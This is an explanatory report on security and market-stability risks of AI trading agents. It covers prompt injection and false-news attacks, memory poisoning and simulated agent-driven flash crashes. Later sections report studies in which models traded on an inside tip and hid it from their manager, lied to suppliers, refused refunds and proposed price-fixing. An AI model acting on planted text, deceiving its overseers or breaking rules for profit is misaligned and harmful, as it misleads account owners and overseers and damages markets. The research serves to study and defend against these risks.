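An attacker can publish false information, such as an invented report that regulators are investigating a company. An agent that accepts the report as fact may sell the stock, which is probably what its owner would want if the report were true. An attacker can also use prompt injection, such as by adding a line to a social-media post that tells any AI system reading it to buy a certain stock. The model receives the post and its owner's instructions as a single stream of text, so it may follow the line as if the owner had written it. Some planted text takes effect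 later, because the agent's software saves it in notes that the model reads in future sessions.

False news moved markets long before AI agents could read it. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*).

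### Why trading raises the stakes

Once an agent's sell order fills, a customer who wants the shares back has to buy them at the current price. The attacker can profit without stealing anything by selling a stock short and then publishing a false report about the company, if the agents' sales push the price down. The survey *SoK* (2026) notes that this gives attackers an economic motive that most prompt injection lacks, because they profit from the manipulated trade itself. Brokers that forbid agents to withdraw money do not prevent this, since the money leaves the account through an ordinary trade.

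An attacker would earn little from a single customer's agent, though. Wang and Saxena estimate that forcing one agent to trade about $16,000 of a thinly traded stock would be worth $5 to $20 to the attacker, and less for a large company's stock. The attacker would earn more if many agents acted on the same report, or if the attacker could take the other side of the trade in a market with few other traders.

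Some options trade in markets like that, and brokers have begun to open options to agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, shows how a small change to an options order can greatly increase the risk. Suppose an agent sells a contract that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the other party chooses. It also buys a contract that lets it sell them at $95 each, and collects a net $1 a share for the pair. Even if the stock becomes worthless, the agent loses only $4 a share, or $400. If it skipped the protective contract and still collected $1 a share, it could lose $99 a share, or $9,900. Misleading text that persuades the agent to skip that contract would therefore multiply its largest possible loss by about 25, even if the agent's view of the stock didn't change. This is a calculation; the researchers did not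 test it by attacking an options agent.

### One unsourced headline

The same paper introduces FARSIGHT, a framework for rating the security of trading agents, and includes a simple test of how models react to a headline. Wang and Saxena gave three models 108 descriptions of a market. Each covered one of three large American stocks, its price over the previous five minutes, and a position of 300 shares that was either new or already down 3%. Half also contained an unsourced report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was investigating the company's accounts. The researchers asked each model three times per description whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade.

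When the report was present, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes sold because the price had fallen, and DeepSeek did so in 89% of cases when a losing position had just dropped another 6%.

The result did not depend on the SEC story. In a smaller test with Luna and DeepSeek, the researchers replaced it with a lowered profit forecast or a chief executive's resignation. They also tried a longer prompt in which analysts summarised the market and a risk manager urged caution. For each combination of headline and prompt, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. With the longer prompt and no headline, the models sold in only four or five of 27.

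Selling on such news may be reasonable, since genuine SEC investigations tend to lower a company's share price, but selling everything because of one unsourced report is harder to justify. The test was also somewhat unfair to the models, because they had to answer with a single order and could not look the claim up. Holding was the only way to act on any doubt. An agent with a search tool might do better if it checked the claim before trading.

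All three are fast, inexpensive models, the kind customers might well choose for an agent that runs all day. Judging by its name, GPT-6 Luna, one of the models behind Robinhood's hosted agents, is a later version of one of the three.

### Four old hoaxes

Wang and Saxena then showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The oldest, a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex, wiped $2.2 billion off the company's value in 16 minutes. The others were the AP tweet, a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, and a 2022 tweet by an account posing as the drugmaker Eli Lilly. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model sold.

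| Model | Emulex press release | AP tweet, president not named | Pentagon report | Eli Lilly tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | Almost never | Almost never | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 99% | 99% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 96% | 90% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the AP and Pentagon hoaxes, and in 307 of those it noted that the report needed confirmation. This is the best sign in the study that a model can wait when the evidence is thin. But Luna sold every time in response to the press release, which was also false.

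For the AP tweet result in the table, the researchers had replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". When they restored the name, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions instead of 96%. Of the 116 answers in which it did not sell, 98 mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini apparently recognised a famous event from its training data rather than judging whether the claim was plausible. Luna's caution could have a similar origin, since the Pentagon hoax is famous too. Recognising old hoaxes does not help a model with a new one, so tests that use famous hoaxes can overstate its caution.

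### Planted instructions

It is not clear whether false news or planted instructions are the greater danger to a trading agent. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested a simple agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, with 15 American stocks. False information changed the agent's decision in 62% of cases and planted instructions in 14%. When the researchers reran the agent without planting anything, none of 150 decisions changed, so chance does not explain the difference. Two invented management scandals changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time.

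The researchers suggest that a stray command to abandon a trading agent's goal looks out of place, whereas its owner has told it to act on news. That seems plausible, but their agent had no tools. An injected instruction has many more ways to cause harm when the agent can search, write files and place orders, so the 14% may understate the risk for the products that brokers now sell.

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap, in the opposite direction. They built a team of agents on GPT-4.1 in which analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager passed reports to one another. The team made daily decisions on four stocks and Bitcoin in the first quarter of 2026. When a tenth of the source material was tampered with, false news steered 19% to 22% of the decisions that could be flipped, and planted instructions steered 24% to 30%. These rates are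 not directly comparable with Wang and Saxena's 62% and 14%, because Na and colleagues counted a decision only if it changed to the trade the attacker wanted, while Wang and Saxena counted any change.

Most of the successful single attacks that Na and colleagues examined changed an agent's decision without changing the final value of the account. For instance, an agent that holds no shares and cannot sell short loses nothing when a false report prompts it to decide to sell. Repeated attacks did more harm. With GPT-4.1, they lowered the team's return over the quarter by about 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on how the agents were organised.

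The crypto agent AIXBT allegedly sent 55.5 ether to an attacker in March 2025 after receiving fraudulent prompts, according to an AI Incident Database entry cited by Na and colleagues. The prompts reportedly came through the agent's dashboard, so the attack was closer to a break-in than to instructions planted on a public website. The brokers' ban on transfers would have blocked this theft.

### Corrupted memory

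*SoK* describes corrupted memory as hard to detect because the agent's behaviour changes gradually. In a trading account, the resulting losses can also look like bad luck.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested trading agents by replaying one month of prices for about 100 American stocks. At intervals, they added invented trades to the file where an agent tracked its holdings. One agent's return fell from 7.8% to 1.9%, and another's from 1.0% to −0.2%.

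In a more severe test, the researchers made the software report the wrong holdings every time the agent checked. One agent kept seeing shares it had already sold, so it kept selling them. Because the simulation allowed short selling, each sale added to a bet against a rising stock, and the agent lost 61% of its money. Another agent always saw a holding of zero and kept buying. It returned 9.8% for the month, more than before, because the stock happened to rise, but far more of its money was in one company.

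These attacks work only if someone can already alter files or software inside the system, so they show how much harm bad records can do, but not how easily a stranger could corrupt them. False news can reach an agent without such access. In the same study, an agent earned 11.6% when it read genuine news and 5.3% when invented stories were mixed in. An otherwise identical agent that read no news earned 7.8%, so the false stories more than cancelled the benefit of reading the news.

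Published code suggests that outsiders might also be able to plant text in an agent's memory. Wang and Saxena examined seven academic trading agents with published code. Four saved memory to disk and reused it without checking its contents. In one, planted text could appear in the log as one of the agent's own past decisions, with a lesson for future trades. Another ran model-written programs directly on the owner's computer, so a misleading article might cause harm well beyond a bad trade.

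### Do newer models resist better?

Much of this evidence comes from models that were already old when the researchers tested them, so better models might solve the problem. There is some evidence of this for planted instructions. Wang and Saxena collected results from a general test of AI agents that included three models released at around the same time. Planted instructions succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

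Even the lowest rate is worrying for an agent that reads the web all day. If each attempt has a 10.7% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.893¹⁰, or about 68%. Attackers who refine their text succeed more often. Wang and Saxena cite success rates for refined text of 63% against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro.

Progress against false news is less clear. When Wang and Saxena repeated their strongest attacks on other models, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 65% of cases, the larger GPT-4o in 44%, and GPT-5, a newer reasoning model, in 45%. GPT-4o ignored invented price indicators, which it could compare with the real ones, but it acted on the invented scandals 93% of the time because nothing else in its input contradicted them.

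Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision in 46% of cases when the false item appeared as an ordinary headline, but never when the researchers placed the same item in a block labelled as adversarial. A real attacker would not supply that label, so the lack of changes in the labelled case is weak evidence of safety in practice.

None of these tests included GPT-6 Sol or Opus 4.8, which Robinhood customers can choose and which may well do better. But even a better model can't always tell a false report from a true one by reading it, because the two can match word for word. It can identify the report as unverified and wait, as Luna did with the AP tweet, but it needs information from another source to find out whether the report is true.

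### Checking a second source

The same limit applies to filters that scan each news item before the agent sees it. A filter can look for text that resembles a command, but a false report contains no commands. Wang and Saxena found that the agent responded more to surface signs of credibility than to the claim itself, and genuine breaking news carries the same signs. A filter strict enough to block false reports would therefore also block much of the genuine news the agent needs.

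The obvious remedy is to record where each item came from and require an independent source to confirm it before the agent trades. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, 14 of which take in news. None described doing both, and the code released for seven of them didn't do both either. Builders copy these designs, and the most popular, TradingAgents, has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers sent their ratings to the first author of each design. One, from the StockAgent project, replied that the team had not considered these issues and would improve the system.

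The review covers research designs, not brokers' own products, and a paper can leave out a protection that the running system has. But with a connected agent, the customer often chooses the news sources, so the broker may be unable to check them.

Some designs have several AI analysts assess the news before a trader acts. Whether this protects against false news depends on how the analysts are organised. In Wang and Saxena's test, false information changed 75% of a single agent's decisions. The rate fell to 9% when three analysts reported separately to a coordinator, which passed a more cautious summary to the trader. When the analysts debated among themselves, the rate was 74%, because they tended to persuade each other to accept the false story.

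*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also found that a coordinator helped. A steady stream of false negative posts cut a single agent's one-month return by 5 to 6 percentage points, but cut the return of a team of three analysts and a coordinator by 0.6 to 4.4 points. The test covered only Apple's stock in November 2021 and used GPT-4o-mini. In both studies the extra analysts made the trader more cautious, but none of them established whether the story was true.

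A real second source could do that, but there is little evidence yet of how well it would work. Wang and Saxena tested the rule only in a simulation where, by design, no other source confirmed the false headline, so the agents ignored it. News outlets often copy one another, so two articles may both go back to the same false post. The researchers also think that checking only the source label would probably have let through all four hoaxes, which came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

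Waiting for confirmation also delays trades on true stories, which may have only one source at first. An hour's delay usually matters little to a customer who plans to hold shares for years. But an agent that tries to profit from breaking news loses much of its advantage by waiting, because the price may already have moved before a second report appears.

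## Many agents selling at once

When a single agent sells on a false headline, its owner bears most of the loss. If hundreds of agents sell the same stock within a few minutes, they push the price down for anyone else selling at that moment. Herding, in which many traders make the same trade at about the same time, is much older than AI, but trading agents can herd without copying or even detecting each other.

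### Copying and reacting alike

In an ordinary panic, people sell because they see others selling. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, uses the word "herding" only for this kind of behaviour, in which investors set aside their own information and follow the crowd. Economists call it "spurious herding" when many traders do the same thing because they happen to have the same information. Agents that share a model, similar instructions or a news feed are prone to spurious herding, since they can all read the same headline, draw the same conclusion and sell.

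A test for whether agents copy each other can miss the risk that many will sell at once. Hansen and Lee ran four language models through an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals. Each participant received a private hint about what an asset was worth, saw how others had traded, and decided whether to trade. The models acted on their own hint in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the set-up, and the professionals in 46% to 51%. The professionals disregarded their hint because of how others had traded in about 20% of decisions, and the models in 0% to 9%. When the models did so, they traded against the trend instead of following it. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models trading with each other did not produce the large price bubbles that human traders do.

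This suggests that agents may be less likely than people to join a mania. It is less reassuring about false headlines, because relying on the news instead of following the crowd makes a trader no safer when everyone has the same news. Hansen and Lee deliberately excluded this problem from their study.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automated traders have already turned a large sale into a crash without false news or an attack. On 6 May 2010, a program began selling a very large position in the American market. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, passed much of what they bought back and forth among themselves. As prices swung more widely, fewer traders were willing to buy, so each sale moved the price further. The market fell about 9%, losing nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. Prices recovered within the hour, but this did not help anyone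 who had sold near the bottom.

Wang and Saxena point out that the programs responded correctly to the prices they received, and that none caused the crash alone. Testing each program separately would therefore not have revealed the danger. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes a similar crash among language-model agents as plausible, for example if they all sell a popular holding at the same time, but does not report an actual case.

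### How alike agents trade

An experiment in October 2026 shows how far agents can converge without any contact. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 agents each traded $100,000 in simulated money at live prices for seven days. The agents ran on four models, and all had the same goal of beating the S&P 500 fund SPY. They worked in groups of ten. Some groups could read each other's posts or notes, while others were isolated.

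All 50 agents running on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, and 46 of the agents did so on the first day. Five of the ten isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second, just as the market opened.

For two of the four models, communication made the agents' portfolios even more alike. Excluding SPY, pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents had on average 14% of their money in the same stocks, compared with 30% to 40% for pairs that could communicate. For Grok, the overlap was 8% in isolation and 20% to 44% on message boards. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol also converged, but on a much safer choice, as they ended up holding almost nothing outside SPY.

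Selling rules spread among agents in a group over several days, although reading a groupmate's new post had no measurable effect on an agent's trades that morning. One Opus agent announced that it would sell half its holding in a fund of chip stocks if the fund lagged SPY by more than 2% on a day when certain other sectors surged. Five others repeated the rule within 80 minutes, and eventually all ten agents in the group had it in their reasoning or notes. A group that shares such a rule can show no sign of trouble until one price move triggers the same sale in every account.

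In a Grok group that shared notes, at least five agents wrote that they would avoid stocks their peers held or would not copy their peers, and the group's holdings overlapped only slightly more than those of the isolated group. The experiment probably overstates how alike real customers' agents would be, because 200 real customers would not all use the same brief.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, presented seven models with 64 market situations. They removed the part of each model's trading that was a simple response to a stock being too cheap or too expensive, and measured how closely the rest matched between models. If these leftover tendencies were independent, they would cancel out in a large crowd. If σ² is the variance of one agent's leftover trading, ρ the average correlation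 between agents and N their number, the variance of the crowd's average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as more agents join, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. At those values, even an unlimited number of agents would cancel each other's tendencies only about as well as two independent traders would.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar tendencies, and whether the same company had built both made no significant difference. But seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from the statistics.

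Trading alike can also be useful. When Ross and colleagues put agents in a simulated market and gave them an accurate estimate of a stock's value, the price stayed closer to that value as the share of agents grew. The researchers then showed every agent comments claiming the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of agents, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. Because the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, the test measures the harm done when all the agents are misled rather than how easy it is to mislead them.

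The largest example with real money comes from the DX Research Group's memecoin game. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a coin called FEET within one hour, with 441 purchases in the busiest minute. According to Barton and colleagues, the vaults' portfolios also became more similar during the game. The share of coins that two vaults had in common, out of all the coins either held, typically rose from about 30% to 47%.

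The same record contains 3,878 bursts of selling, in which at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes. That threshold is low, because the fleet averaged about 100 transactions every ten minutes. Nearly 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling, so the fleet rarely traded in only one direction, but a period with 400 purchases and one sale might count towards that figure. The rush into FEET is hard to attribute to the shared model alone, since the agents chose from only 12 coins and people also rush into memecoins.

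### A market with 400 agents in it

Wang and Saxena built a simulated market to find how far a price would fall if many agents sold together, which none of these studies shows. They used the decisions they had recorded when they showed three inexpensive models an unsourced report of an SEC investigation.

The market has one stock, worth exactly $100, and runs for an hour in steps of one second. Apart from small random movements, two forces determine the price:

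- **Price impact.** Each share sold, after subtracting purchases, lowers the price by $0.0004. The effect can grow fivefold if the price has been swinging during the past minute, because buyers become scarcer at such times.
- **Value traders.** These traders know that the stock is worth $100. For every dollar that the price is below that, they buy 80 shares a second, and they sell at the same rate when it is above.

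Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, the time the researchers measured for TradingAgents, the popular academic design. The agents start at different moments, so their decisions are spread over the 240 seconds. An agent that decides to sell puts all 300 shares into one order, as the models did in the headline test.

After ten minutes, the false headline appears. Each agent has a 14 in 15 chance of seeing it, the share of the reviewed academic designs that read news, so about 373 of the 400 agents see it. If they all sell, as DeepSeek and Gemini did in the test, they sell 112,000 shares in 240 seconds, or about 467 a second. The price stops falling when value traders buy at the same rate. They buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100, so the price settles about $5.80 (467/80) below $100, near $94.20.

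The actual fall is deeper because the orders do not arrive evenly. One 300-share order lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one, so a few extra orders in quick succession can lower it by several more dollars before the value traders catch up. With 400 agents, the lowest price averaged about 9.6% below the stock's true value.

Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The table compares the predicted fall with how often the simulated market crashed when the agents traded as DeepSeek did.

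| Agents | Fall if orders arrived evenly | Runs that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.46 | 2% |
| 150 | $2.19 | 30% |
| 200 | $2.92 | 92% |
| 300 | $4.38 | 100% |
| 400 | $5.83 | 100% |

The results for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these, and the market crashed in every run with 300 or more agents, whichever model the agents followed. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Luna make decisions live, based on prices the agents had already moved, instead of using its recorded answers. In these live runs, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400.

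The speed of a sale matters as much as the number of shares. In another test without a headline, an ordinary seller sold 120,000 shares, the same number that 400 agents hold together, over ten minutes, and the price fell only 2.6%. After the agents' faster sale, the price recovered within minutes, but their owners were on average 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares.

### When agents deepen a crash

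Agents can also worsen a crash without having read false news. Wang and Saxena simulated a large outside seller pushing the price down 9.2% in five minutes, similar to the crash of 2010. DeepSeek often sold a losing position after a sharp fall. The price fell 13.8% with 200 agents that behaved this way, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800.

This is closer to an ordinary panic, because each agent's sale lowers the price that prompts the next agent to sell. The effect also depends heavily on the model. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall, and 800 agents following its decisions deepened the crash only to 11.6%. Luna did not react to price changes alone, so it did not deepen the crash.

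A modest sale can turn into a crash in this way. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, the ten-minute sale that would otherwise lower the price by 2.6% made it fall by at least 5% in 94% of runs.

The researchers then varied the agents' speed, models and instructions. The first row repeats the standard DeepSeek case with fewer runs, so its result for 200 agents differs slightly from the one above.

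| Agents in the market | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Outside crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, deciding every 240 seconds | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Deciding every 120 seconds | 100% | 100% | 24.6% |
| Deciding every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Each agent on its own cycle, 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

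Faster agents do more damage because they sell while prices are still falling, before the value traders have absorbed the earlier orders. Quicker models therefore won't necessarily make agents safer, since a quick exit may help one owner while making the crash worse for everyone.

Mixing the three models barely changed the response to the headline, because all three tend to sell when they see it. Mixing helped more in the outside crash, where a third of the agents followed Luna and did not react to the price.

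The investor types were a buy-and-hold saver, a momentum trader, a value investor, a cautious retiree and a day trader. The savers and value investors mostly kept their shares after the headline, which prevented nearly all crashes with 200 agents but none with 400. Luna had been harmless in the outside crash, but with these instructions its momentum traders sold when the price fell, deepening the crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

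Varying the agents' timing helped most. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the selling spread out and gradually tailed off. The market crashed in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600. Splitting each sale into smaller orders had a similar effect. With four orders per sale, the market never crashed with 200 agents but always crashed with 400. Each of these differences raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but enough agents can still cause one.

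### Why the exchange's pause did not start

American exchanges already have a rule against sudden falls in a single stock, called Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's model of the rule for large stocks, the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The researchers added the rule to their market and ran the headline test 300 times, with 200 or 400 agents and each of the three models. The pause never started, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and pulled the average down along with the price. If a stock trades at $100 for three minutes and then slides steadily to $95 over the next two, its five-minute average is $99 and its lower limit is $94.05, so it has lost 5% without reaching the limit. The limit keeps falling as the slide continues.

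A burst of orders may briefly push the price to the limit, but the value traders can raise it again by buying within 15 seconds. The price still fell 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents and the rule in place.

The rule did partly work during the outside crash, which was faster. It paused trading twice per run, and the agents deepened the fall to 12.9%, compared with 17.3% without it. The safeguards the researchers tested inside the agents' own software worked better, and belong with the other controls on trading agents.

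### How much of this could happen in a real market

The simulated stock is thinly traded. Selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6%, while the same sale would hardly move the price of a stock like Apple. Wang and Saxena therefore repeated the test in deeper markets and found that the number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to the market's depth. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price every time. The researchers note that 1,500 is only about 1% of the agentic accounts that Robinhood reported in September.

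That comparison makes a crash sound easier than it is. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock, far more than the roughly $1,700 that Robinhood's agentic accounts held on average. The 1,500 agents together hold $45 million, all in one stock, which equals 18% of the $250 million in all of Robinhood's agentic accounts in October. Even the basic case with 400 agents would require about 7,000 average accounts invested entirely in that stock. At their present size, these accounts could plausibly disturb a small company's shares or a minor cryptocurrency, but not the whole stock market. This could change if the accounts grow, or if agents use options and borrowed money to take larger positions.

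The simulation also leaves out many differences between customers. Real customers own different stocks, write different instructions and run their agents at different times, and many agents would have no position in the company named in the headline. At Interactive Brokers and Scalable Capital, a person must approve each order, which spreads the orders out further and gives some customers time to doubt the story. In tests with 200 agents, varying the timing and varying the investor types each sharply reduced crashes, which supports this argument.

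Agents with different owners can still make the same trades. The DX vaults had thousands of owners with their own instructions and settings, yet many of their agents rushed to buy FEET at the same time. Agents' schedules can also coincide, particularly if customers ask them to trade when the market opens.

Other parts of the simulation could make its results too mild. Its value traders always know the true price and never stop buying, whereas real buyers may withdraw when they cannot tell why a stock is falling. The simulation also leaves out other automated traders, which joined the selling in 2010.

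### The Bank of England's warning

In April 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said the Bank's tests of AI risks would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs when markets are under stress, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that agents which "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" could "amplify volatility in stress". She thought this especially likely if the agents' objectives drifted from the original ones. She also said that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this "could change quickly".

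Press reports made the warning sound more definite, as in The Next Web's headline *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). In the speech, Breeden mentioned a meltdown only when she asked whether markets need controls that could limit or stop all trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown", and she did not predict that they would.

The Bank is also working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, on a simulated market where language models manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) listed the work as ongoing in June. The partners want to learn what makes agents trade alike and whether the agents amplify shocks. BIS also plans to compare the agents with older programs that follow fixed rules.

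## Breaking rules to make a profit

The agents that crash the price in Wang and Saxena's simulation break no rules, since any shareholder may sell after bad news. But sometimes the most profitable trade is one that the law or the account owner forbids. A broker's automatic checks offer little protection against these trades, because a purchase based on confidential information looks like any other. Whether the agent places such an order therefore depends largely on the model.

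### An inside tip

Insider trading means buying or selling a company's shares based on important information the public doesn't have. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined whether GPT-4 would do it.

The experiment was a text role-play. GPT-4 played Alpha, a trading bot that managed a firm's portfolio under pressure to perform and exchanged messages with the staff. A colleague told Alpha about an unannounced merger. Company policy forbade trading on such tips. Alpha chose what to trade and then had to explain its decision to its manager. If Alpha had traded on the tip and hidden this, the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger beforehand.

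*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) recounts that GPT-4 traded on the tip and then avoided disclosing it, although its prompt contained no instruction to lie. The Apollo researchers also varied the instructions, from permitting the trade or stressing profit to strongly discouraging it. The wording substantially changed how often GPT-4 made the trade, although the tip and the pressure stayed the same.

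### The same test with newer models

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on seven publicly downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Each model played the trader both alone and as a team of three agents. One agent gathered information (including the tip), a second recommended an investment, and a third made the trade and reported to the manager.

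The researchers combined four sets of instructions, ranging from "ethical" to "ruthless", with five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the organisation's survival or a high risk of getting caught. They ran every combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs and 14,000 team runs. Another AI model judged the outcomes.

| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team of three |
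|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35% | 68% |
| Also hid the tip in the report | 32% | 62% |
| Also kept up the lie when asked directly | 31% | 62% |
| Traded on the tip, survival at stake | 42% | 96% |
| Kept up the lie, survival at stake | 36% | 87% |

Agents that traded on the tip hid it about nine times in ten, whether they worked alone or in a team. Teams deceived the manager more often mainly because they made the forbidden trade more often. One plausible reason is that teams divide the work, so by the time the third agent acts, another agent has already turned the tip into a recommendation.

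Instructions mattered a lot for single agents. With ruthless instructions, single agents kept up the lie in 60% of runs, about twice their overall rate. Instructions mattered less for teams when survival was at stake. Under that pressure, teams with ethical instructions still kept up the lie in 80% of runs, 71 percentage points more than single agents did.

These models are much weaker than the ones brokers now offer, so the rates are a poor guide to what GPT-6 Sol or Opus 4.8 would do with the same tip. Onyame and colleagues cut the share of team runs with a sustained lie from 62% to 30% by training the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading. The share fell to 15% after a second stage, in which a small honesty-trained model guided each model's word choices as it wrote.

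### High profits without an agreement

Besides breaking a known rule, as in insider trading, trading programs can learn to behave like a cartel, a group of sellers or buyers that agree not to compete, without ever communicating. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this in a simulated market where a few speculators know something about an asset's value that other traders do not. Each speculator would profit if they all traded on that information cautiously.

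In a simplified example, two speculators know that a share trading at $100 is worth $112. Each share they buy raises the price by 10 cents, and they pay the final price for all their shares.

- If each buys 30 shares, the price reaches $106 and each makes $180.
- If one buys 40 and the other 30, the price reaches $107. The larger buyer makes $200 and the other $150.
- If both buy 40, the price reaches $108 and each makes only $160.

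In a single round, each trader does better by buying 40, whatever the other does. Competition therefore pushes the price closer to the share's true value, which helps the people who sell to them.

The speculators in the simulation are programs that use reinforcement learning. They start without a strategy, try different orders, and repeat the ones that paid. Dou and colleagues write the problem that each program tries to solve as

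V(s) = max over x of { E[u | s, x] + ρE[V(s′) | s, x] }

Here s is the state of the market, x the order, u the immediate profit, and s′ the state that follows. V is the value of a state, E means the expected amount, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. A program that solves this problem will give up some profit now if that leads to a better state later.

Two mechanisms can then keep orders small. The first is a price trigger. Each program buys 30 shares while the price stays near $106, but switches to 40 for a while if the price goes higher. Buying 40 gains a program $20 in the first round and costs it $20 in every round of retaliation. If the discount factor ρ is 0.9, two rounds of retaliation cost $18 + $16.20 = $34.20 in today's terms, which is more than the $20 gained by cheating. This works only if other people's random trades are small enough for the programs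 to notice a $1 difference in the price.

The second mechanism, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning, comes from faulty learning and needs no retaliation. Suppose a program tries a large order and loses money because random trades moved the price against it. It rates large orders as bad and stops placing them, so it never gets the later results that could show the loss was bad luck. Small orders lose less when luck is bad, so the program is less likely to drop them. If all the programs learn this way, they all end up trading cautiously.

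In the simulations, Dou and colleagues found that such programs kept their profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which he takes to mean a secret agreement. "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" he asks. The objection matters in law, where it may be necessary to decide whether a machine can intend anything, but people who sell at $106 instead of $108 lose the same amount whether or not the programs' behavior is called collusion.

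The finding has little bearing on today's retail trading agents. The simulated speculators have private information and trade enough to move the price, whereas an agent with $1,700 trades too little to move the price of a large stock, so it gains nothing by holding back. Also, a reinforcement learner discovers restraint over many rounds of trial and error, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about cartels and can propose one by email if it has an account.

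### Judged only on the bank balance

Some models have broken rules to make a profit in simulations run by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models manage businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Andon Labs instructs it to maximise profit and tells it that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

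The results for September 2026 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The balances are averages from games each model played alone.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct in solo and Arena games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for; did not fix prices |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six Arena games |
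| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds; did not fix prices |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; considered and rejected price-fixing about 30 times |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number. In one clear case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly those amounts. In another game, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but not received. The competitor matched that price.

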